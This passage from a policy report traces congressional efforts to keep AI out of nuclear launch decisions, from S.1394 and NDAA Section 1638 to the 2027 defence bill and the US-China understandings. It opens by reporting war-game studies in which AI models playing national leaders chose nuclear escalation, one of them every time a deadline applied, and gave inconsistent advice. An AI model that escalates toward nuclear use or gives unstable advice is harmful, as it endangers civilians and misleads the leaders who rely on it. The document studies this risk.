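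One model, GPT-5.2, used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This is worrying because a president would need nuclear advice under extreme time pressure. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so the scenarios themselves may explain some of the change.

The rules also encouraged escalation, because the side that chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The study had no human players for comparison, and 21 games are too few for precise estimates. Since the models acted as leaders, the study cannot show whether a human leader would take a model's advice.

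A larger test found much less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, with fixed options and no ongoing contest to win. Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers on escalation, though the models threatened to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. The contrast with Payne's results suggests that his set-up accounts for much of the aggression he observed.

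The models were inconsistent, however. The researchers asked each question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, a model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in some runs but did neither in others. A president who asked once would not know that asking again might produce different advice. S.1394 would not have barred such a model from the president's briefing, as long as a person gave the launch order.

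### Section 1638

In December 2024 Congress passed something weaker. Section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2025 begins with a nonbinding passage that welcomes the "considered use" of AI to strengthen early-warning networks and communications, provided that it does not expose the most critical strategic assets to compromise. A statement of policy follows, which AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, reproduces. Under it, the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Congress applied this to:

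- how the weapons themselves work
- "the validation of communications from command authorities"
- the rule that there must be "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on using nuclear weapons

The second item covers authentication, which S.1394 did not mention. But the third protects human action only in carrying out the president's decision, while the 2022 review had also covered how the president reaches it.

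| Use of software | 2022 review | S.1394 | Section 1638 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires by itself | Against policy | Forbidden | Against policy, with no penalty |
| Picks targets for a person to approve | Allowed if people take the critical steps | Probably allowed | Allowed if people carry out the order |
| Assesses a warning | Allowed if people take the critical steps in informing the president | Allowed | Encouraged, with care |

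A statement of policy is weaker than a funding ban because it doesn't take away anyone's power to act. Under a funding ban, officials break the law if they spend money on what Congress has forbidden, and auditors can trace the spending. Section 1638 contains no funding ban and uses the word "should". If a later administration decided that an automated launch system was compatible with nuclear safeguards, Congress would have to pass another law to stop it.

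The provision still had some value. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a statement by Encode, an advocacy group that lobbied for the provision, describes it as the first American law on AI in nuclear weapons systems. Lieu and Markey cited the provision in September 2026 when they urged Trump to seek the same commitment from China, according to IANS's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes* (2026). They wrote that the United States "already requires" a human in the loop, which is stronger than the wording Congress passed.

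Lieu's office said he and Markey had written the provision. Encode names Markey, Lieu and Representative Sara Jacobs as its champions and does not mention Merkley. Merkley's known part in the effort is his support for the stricter bill, which failed.

### The understanding with China

A month before Section 1638 became law, Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Lima and, by the American account, agreed that people must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. A Chinese government summary made the same point, according to a report in Dawn. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters in the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before. Even a one-sentence statement was some progress, because Beijing had suspended nuclear talks four months earlier.

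The sentence was a political understanding that neither defined human control nor provided a way to verify it. It covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so both countries remain free to automate the warnings and advice behind that decision. China gave up little by agreeing, unless it had been planning to let a machine decide. The main benefit was that any later move towards automated launch would visibly break a promise. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have promised in some form to keep people in control.

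## Arms control without a treaty and a new launch ban in Congress, 2025 to 2026

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, New START had about a year left. On 16 July, the 80th anniversary of the first nuclear test, Merkley joined Markey and three other senators in introducing S.Res.323, a resolution on reversing the arms race. According to *On 80th Anniversary of Trinity Test, Sen. Markey Introduces Resolution* (Office of Senator Edward Markey, 2025), it would urge the president to renounce first use, accept limits on his sole authority to start a nuclear war, negotiate reductions with Russia and China, stop producing new nuclear weapons and keep the moratorium on testing. Such a resolution states the Senate's opinion and has no legal force.

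S.Res.323 also addresses launch on warning, which Markey's first-use bills did not. The *S.Res.323 Backgrounder for Senate Offices*, which gives Markey's staff as the contact, lists an end to "hair-trigger" launch policies among the resolution's aims, in order to "extend decision time and reduce pressure on military and civilian leaders". In 1986, Merkley had reported a similar worry about hurried Soviet commanders. Unlike the AI launch bill, the resolution also addresses how long a person would have to think.

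Neither the briefing nor Markey's press release mentions AI. Merkley's statement in the release was about nuclear weapons in general. He said the world had changed a great deal since his time as an analyst, but the dangers of nuclear weapons had not.

In 2021 the working group asked how long the Minuteman III could last. According to the briefing, the Air Force has since confirmed that the missile can serve until 2050. The briefing calls for cancelling the missile's replacement, Sentinel, which is now projected to cost $141 billion.

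In late October 2025 Trump announced that the United States would resume nuclear testing. Merkley and 15 other Democratic senators objected in a letter on 5 November (Office of Senator Rosen, 2025). Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Jacky Rosen of Nevada, whose states hosted many of the old tests, signed first. The senators argued that computer models and subcritical experiments, which stop short of a nuclear explosion, already show that the weapons work. They said the directors of the weapons laboratories had confirmed this again that year. They also warned that Russia had promised to test if the United States did. The United States has conducted more than 1,000 tests, so a general return to testing would probably teach its rivals more than it would teach American scientists.

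### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. That week Merkley led 18 other members of Congress in a letter to Trump (reproduced in Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, *Merkley, Senate and House Lawmakers*, 2026). They asked for an "executive understanding" with Russia, under which both countries would keep observing the treaty's limits while they negotiated a successor. Russia had offered in September 2025 to observe the limits for a year if the United States formally agreed to do the same, but the two governments never reached such an arrangement.

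An understanding between presidents would have been much easier to conclude than a treaty because it needs no vote in the Senate, where New START had depended on 13 Republicans. But either president could drop it at will, and neither could fully check the other's compliance. Russia had suspended its part in the treaty's inspections and data exchanges in 2023, and satellites can count silos and submarines but not the warheads on each missile. The letter's signers noted that Russia had stayed below the limits anyway, and they wanted any lasting agreement to be verifiable.

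Even an arrangement that was hard to verify could have slowed the quickest kind of build-up, putting more warheads on existing missiles. Congress had begun to prepare for this. Liang (2026) reports in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* that it had paid to reopen launch tubes on Ohio-class submarines and had ordered the Pentagon to plan for adding warheads to the Minuteman III. Supporters of a larger force argue that the United States may have to deter Russia and China at the same time, which the negotiators of 2010 did not have to plan for. Opponents expect both rivals to match any increase. Merkley's proposal would have restrained Russia but not China, so it could only have postponed the debate over a larger force.

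### Golden Dome

The working group's requests in 2021 had included limits on missile defence. On 17 June 2026 its four co-chairs and six colleagues wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about Golden Dome, Trump's planned system for shooting down missiles aimed at the United States. They complained mainly that the administration was proposing to spend $185 billion without telling Congress how many interceptors it would build or what they were for, according to the Office of Senator Jeff Merkley's *As Trump Requests $1.5 Trillion for Pentagon, Sens. Markey and Merkley Press* (2026).

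The co-chairs relied on work by the Congressional Budget Office, Merkley's former employer, which had estimated that Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion and that even a $3 trillion system would fall short of Trump's promise to end the missile threat forever. The Pentagon rejected the estimate without sharing the information the office needed to improve it. The Senate's defence spending bill for fiscal 2027 still contains $9.4 billion for Golden Dome, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*.

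One of the letter's questions was how the administration expected China and Russia to react. Merkley's figures from 1986 give a rough idea of why this matters. On those figures, about 270 of 1,400 Soviet silo missiles would have survived an American attack. Suppose the United States could also have shot down 200 missiles in flight. The number getting through would have been:

- if Moscow fired on warning: 1,400 − 200 = 1,200
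- if Moscow waited: 270 − 200 = 70

With the defence, the Soviet Union would have lost 94% of its striking power by waiting, compared with 81% without it. A defence too small to stop a full attack could therefore still make an opponent more anxious to launch early. Mobile missiles and submarines reduce this pressure.

A missile shield may instead give the country that owns it more time to decide, because a president who can shoot down a single stray missile has less reason to retaliate before finding out what happened. The effect of missile defence on the risk of a hasty launch therefore depends partly on its size and on which government is deciding. The administration had not disclosed the size or purpose of this shield.

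### The Saudi agreement

On 15 October 2026 Merkley and Markey introduced a resolution to block a civilian nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia. They objected that the agreement did not bar the kingdom from enriching uranium or require the strictest international inspections (Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026). On 1 December the sponsors expected a Senate vote within days, but the resolution looked unlikely to succeed (Zengerle, *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*, 2026).

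### The case for new tactical weapons

The Pentagon spent much of 2026 reviewing its nuclear strategy. On 5 August Elbridge Colby, by then under secretary of defense for policy, and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of STRATCOM, previewed the results at a conference near Omaha. They wanted to give presidents more limited options, which probably meant more tactical weapons.

Colby was less worried about a mass attack on the United States than about a regional war in which an opponent used a few nuclear weapons, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026). He said the president would probably refuse to give the order if the only available reply was a catastrophe "way out of proportion to whatever we're fighting about". The 2018 review had justified the W76-2 in much the same way. Correll argued that more varied launchers would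 leave an opponent unsure what the United States had in the region and so less willing to use nuclear weapons there. Both men said that declared policy, which already allowed first use in extreme circumstances, would not change.

Markey and Merkley wrote to Hegseth on 24 November, urging him "to drop these plans immediately" (Wilkins, 2026, *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of “Tactical” Nuclear Weapons*). They warned that the idea of a "limited" nuclear war could lead to uncontrolled escalation, according to the Greek aviation writer Καραϊωσηφίδης (2026, *ΗΠΑ*). Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Breaking Defense that American strategists have traditionally associated smaller warheads with the first steps of escalation.

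The two senators and the Pentagon disagree about how uncertainty affects an opponent. Correll considers it an advantage, but the working group called it a danger in 2021, when it objected that the W76-2 looks like any other Trident in flight. Both could be right, because uncertainty may discourage an opponent from starting a war, but it also leaves that opponent's leaders guessing, with minutes to decide, once missiles are in the air.

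The group's objection to the W76-2 gives some support to Colby's plan. A short-range missile or a bomb from an aircraft is harder to mistake for the start of an all-out strike than a missile from a strategic submarine. But the United States already has nuclear bombs for aircraft, is building a new air-launched cruise missile and expects to field a sea-launched one by 2032. Colby therefore has to show that an opponent who doubts the United States would use any of these weapons would believe it would use another. Merkley and Markey need to explain what else would deter a small nuclear strike if a president really would refuse to answer it with a large one. The working group's answer in 2021 was conventional forces, which may be less convincing in a regional war that the United States is losing.

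### The launch ban in the 2027 defence bill

Other senators revived the AI measure that Merkley had cosponsored in 2023. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the NDAA for fiscal 2027. The draft would prohibit using AI and autonomous systems for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Section 1638, which Congress passed in 2024, used the weaker wording "should not" for its limits on AI.

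The committee took most of its language on military AI from a bill that two senior Democrats, Jack Reed of Rhode Island and Chris Coons of Delaware, had introduced two days earlier. It also used large parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona and Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. The Republican majority accepted the text, giving the launch ban the Republican support in the Senate that S.1394 had lacked.

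Merkley does not sit on the committee. The Arms Control Association traces the idea of the ban to the 2023 effort by Markey, Lieu, Beyer and Buck and does not mention him.

The committee was working against a deadline, because on 5 June Trump had ordered the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. S.1394 had guarded against such a rewrite by using the directive's definition as it stood on the date of enactment. Trump's order covered military AI in general, so it did not necessarily mean that he wanted to automate nuclear launches.

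The draft would write the directive's main principle, "appropriate levels of human judgment", into law and set standards for it. Operators would need adequate monitoring data and the ability to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down. The system would have to record how it selected targets. S.1394 had required "meaningful" control without setting such standards. The committee still supported the technology and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of it. It also gave the job of checking these systems to a testing office whose budget the administration wanted to cut by two-thirds.

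### What the ban leaves out

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, had introduced a separate bill on 2 June that would ban the use of AI in targeting nuclear weapons. The committee left this ban out of its draft, which is about the decision to fire. Software could therefore still choose the missiles' targets, provided that a person decided whether to launch them. S.1394 had probably left this gap open too.

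The 2026 war with Iran gave a conventional example of the risk when a missile strike on a school near a military base killed 175 people, most of them young girls. The technology scholar Kevin Baker, whom O'Shaughnessy and Oyer quote, argued that Maven, a system the US military uses to identify targets, had relied on outdated information. The school had stopped being part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016. Baker blamed the people who had failed to update a database and those who had built a system fast enough to make the mistake deadly. Requiring a person to give the order to fire does little to prevent this kind of error, because that person may have no reason to doubt the target.

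Nuclear targeting usually allows more time for checking, because planners prepare most targets long in advance and silos do not move. A complete ban could also stop planners from using AI to find mistakes in a target list or to estimate how many civilians a strike would kill. The argument for Gillibrand's ban is stronger for mobile missiles, which planners would have to find and target quickly. AI that can search satellite images makes this more feasible. It would also threaten the weapons that let an opponent wait out an attack, giving that opponent a new reason to fire early.

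Like S.1394, the committee's ban does not cover warning systems, because software that wrongly reports an attack does not itself make a "decision to initiate" anything. The draft adds the word "detonation", which seems to cover a weapon that people have already launched or put in place. But the ban refers only to starting a nuclear attack, whereas the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review also promised to keep people involved in a decision to stop one.

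### One bill, two nuclear policies

The draft that contains the launch ban also recommends new air-launched and ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, according to Liang. Merkley had tried in 2018 and 2019 to block intermediate-range ground-launched missiles, and the November letter opposed new tactical weapons of any kind. A senator who shares his positions would have to accept the weapons to get the ban, or vote against both.

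Merkley had accepted a similar bargain over New START. In June, Kelly rejected one, voting against the defence bill in committee even though it contained his own language on human responsibility. He cited the bill's $1.15 trillion cost and Trump's defiance of Congress in going to war with Iran. The committee approved the bill 18 to 9.

The House passed its own version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House bill with the Senate committee's draft. Congress had not finished the NDAA by the start of December, so the launch ban was not yet law. Negotiators from the two chambers often drop provisions from the final text, and they could still remove the ban while keeping the tactical weapons.

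### A pledge from Xi

Markey and Lieu also tried to get a commitment from China. In a letter on 15 September, they asked Trump to raise the subject at a meeting with Xi Jinping planned for the following week, writing that "AI should never launch a nuclear weapon by itself". IANS attributes the letter only to Markey and Lieu, so Merkley does not appear to have signed it.

Two months later, after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during the November summit of Asia-Pacific economies, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). He added that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI.

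A nuclear launch is a major military action, so the new understanding seems to cover what Markey and Lieu wanted. It is also broader than Biden's 2024 understanding with Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But its wording is looser, since Bessent spoke of people being "involved" rather than in control, which could mean only that they approve a machine's recommendation. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. The timing is weak evidence that the letter had any effect, because Beijing had already accepted the nuclear part of the principle under Biden.
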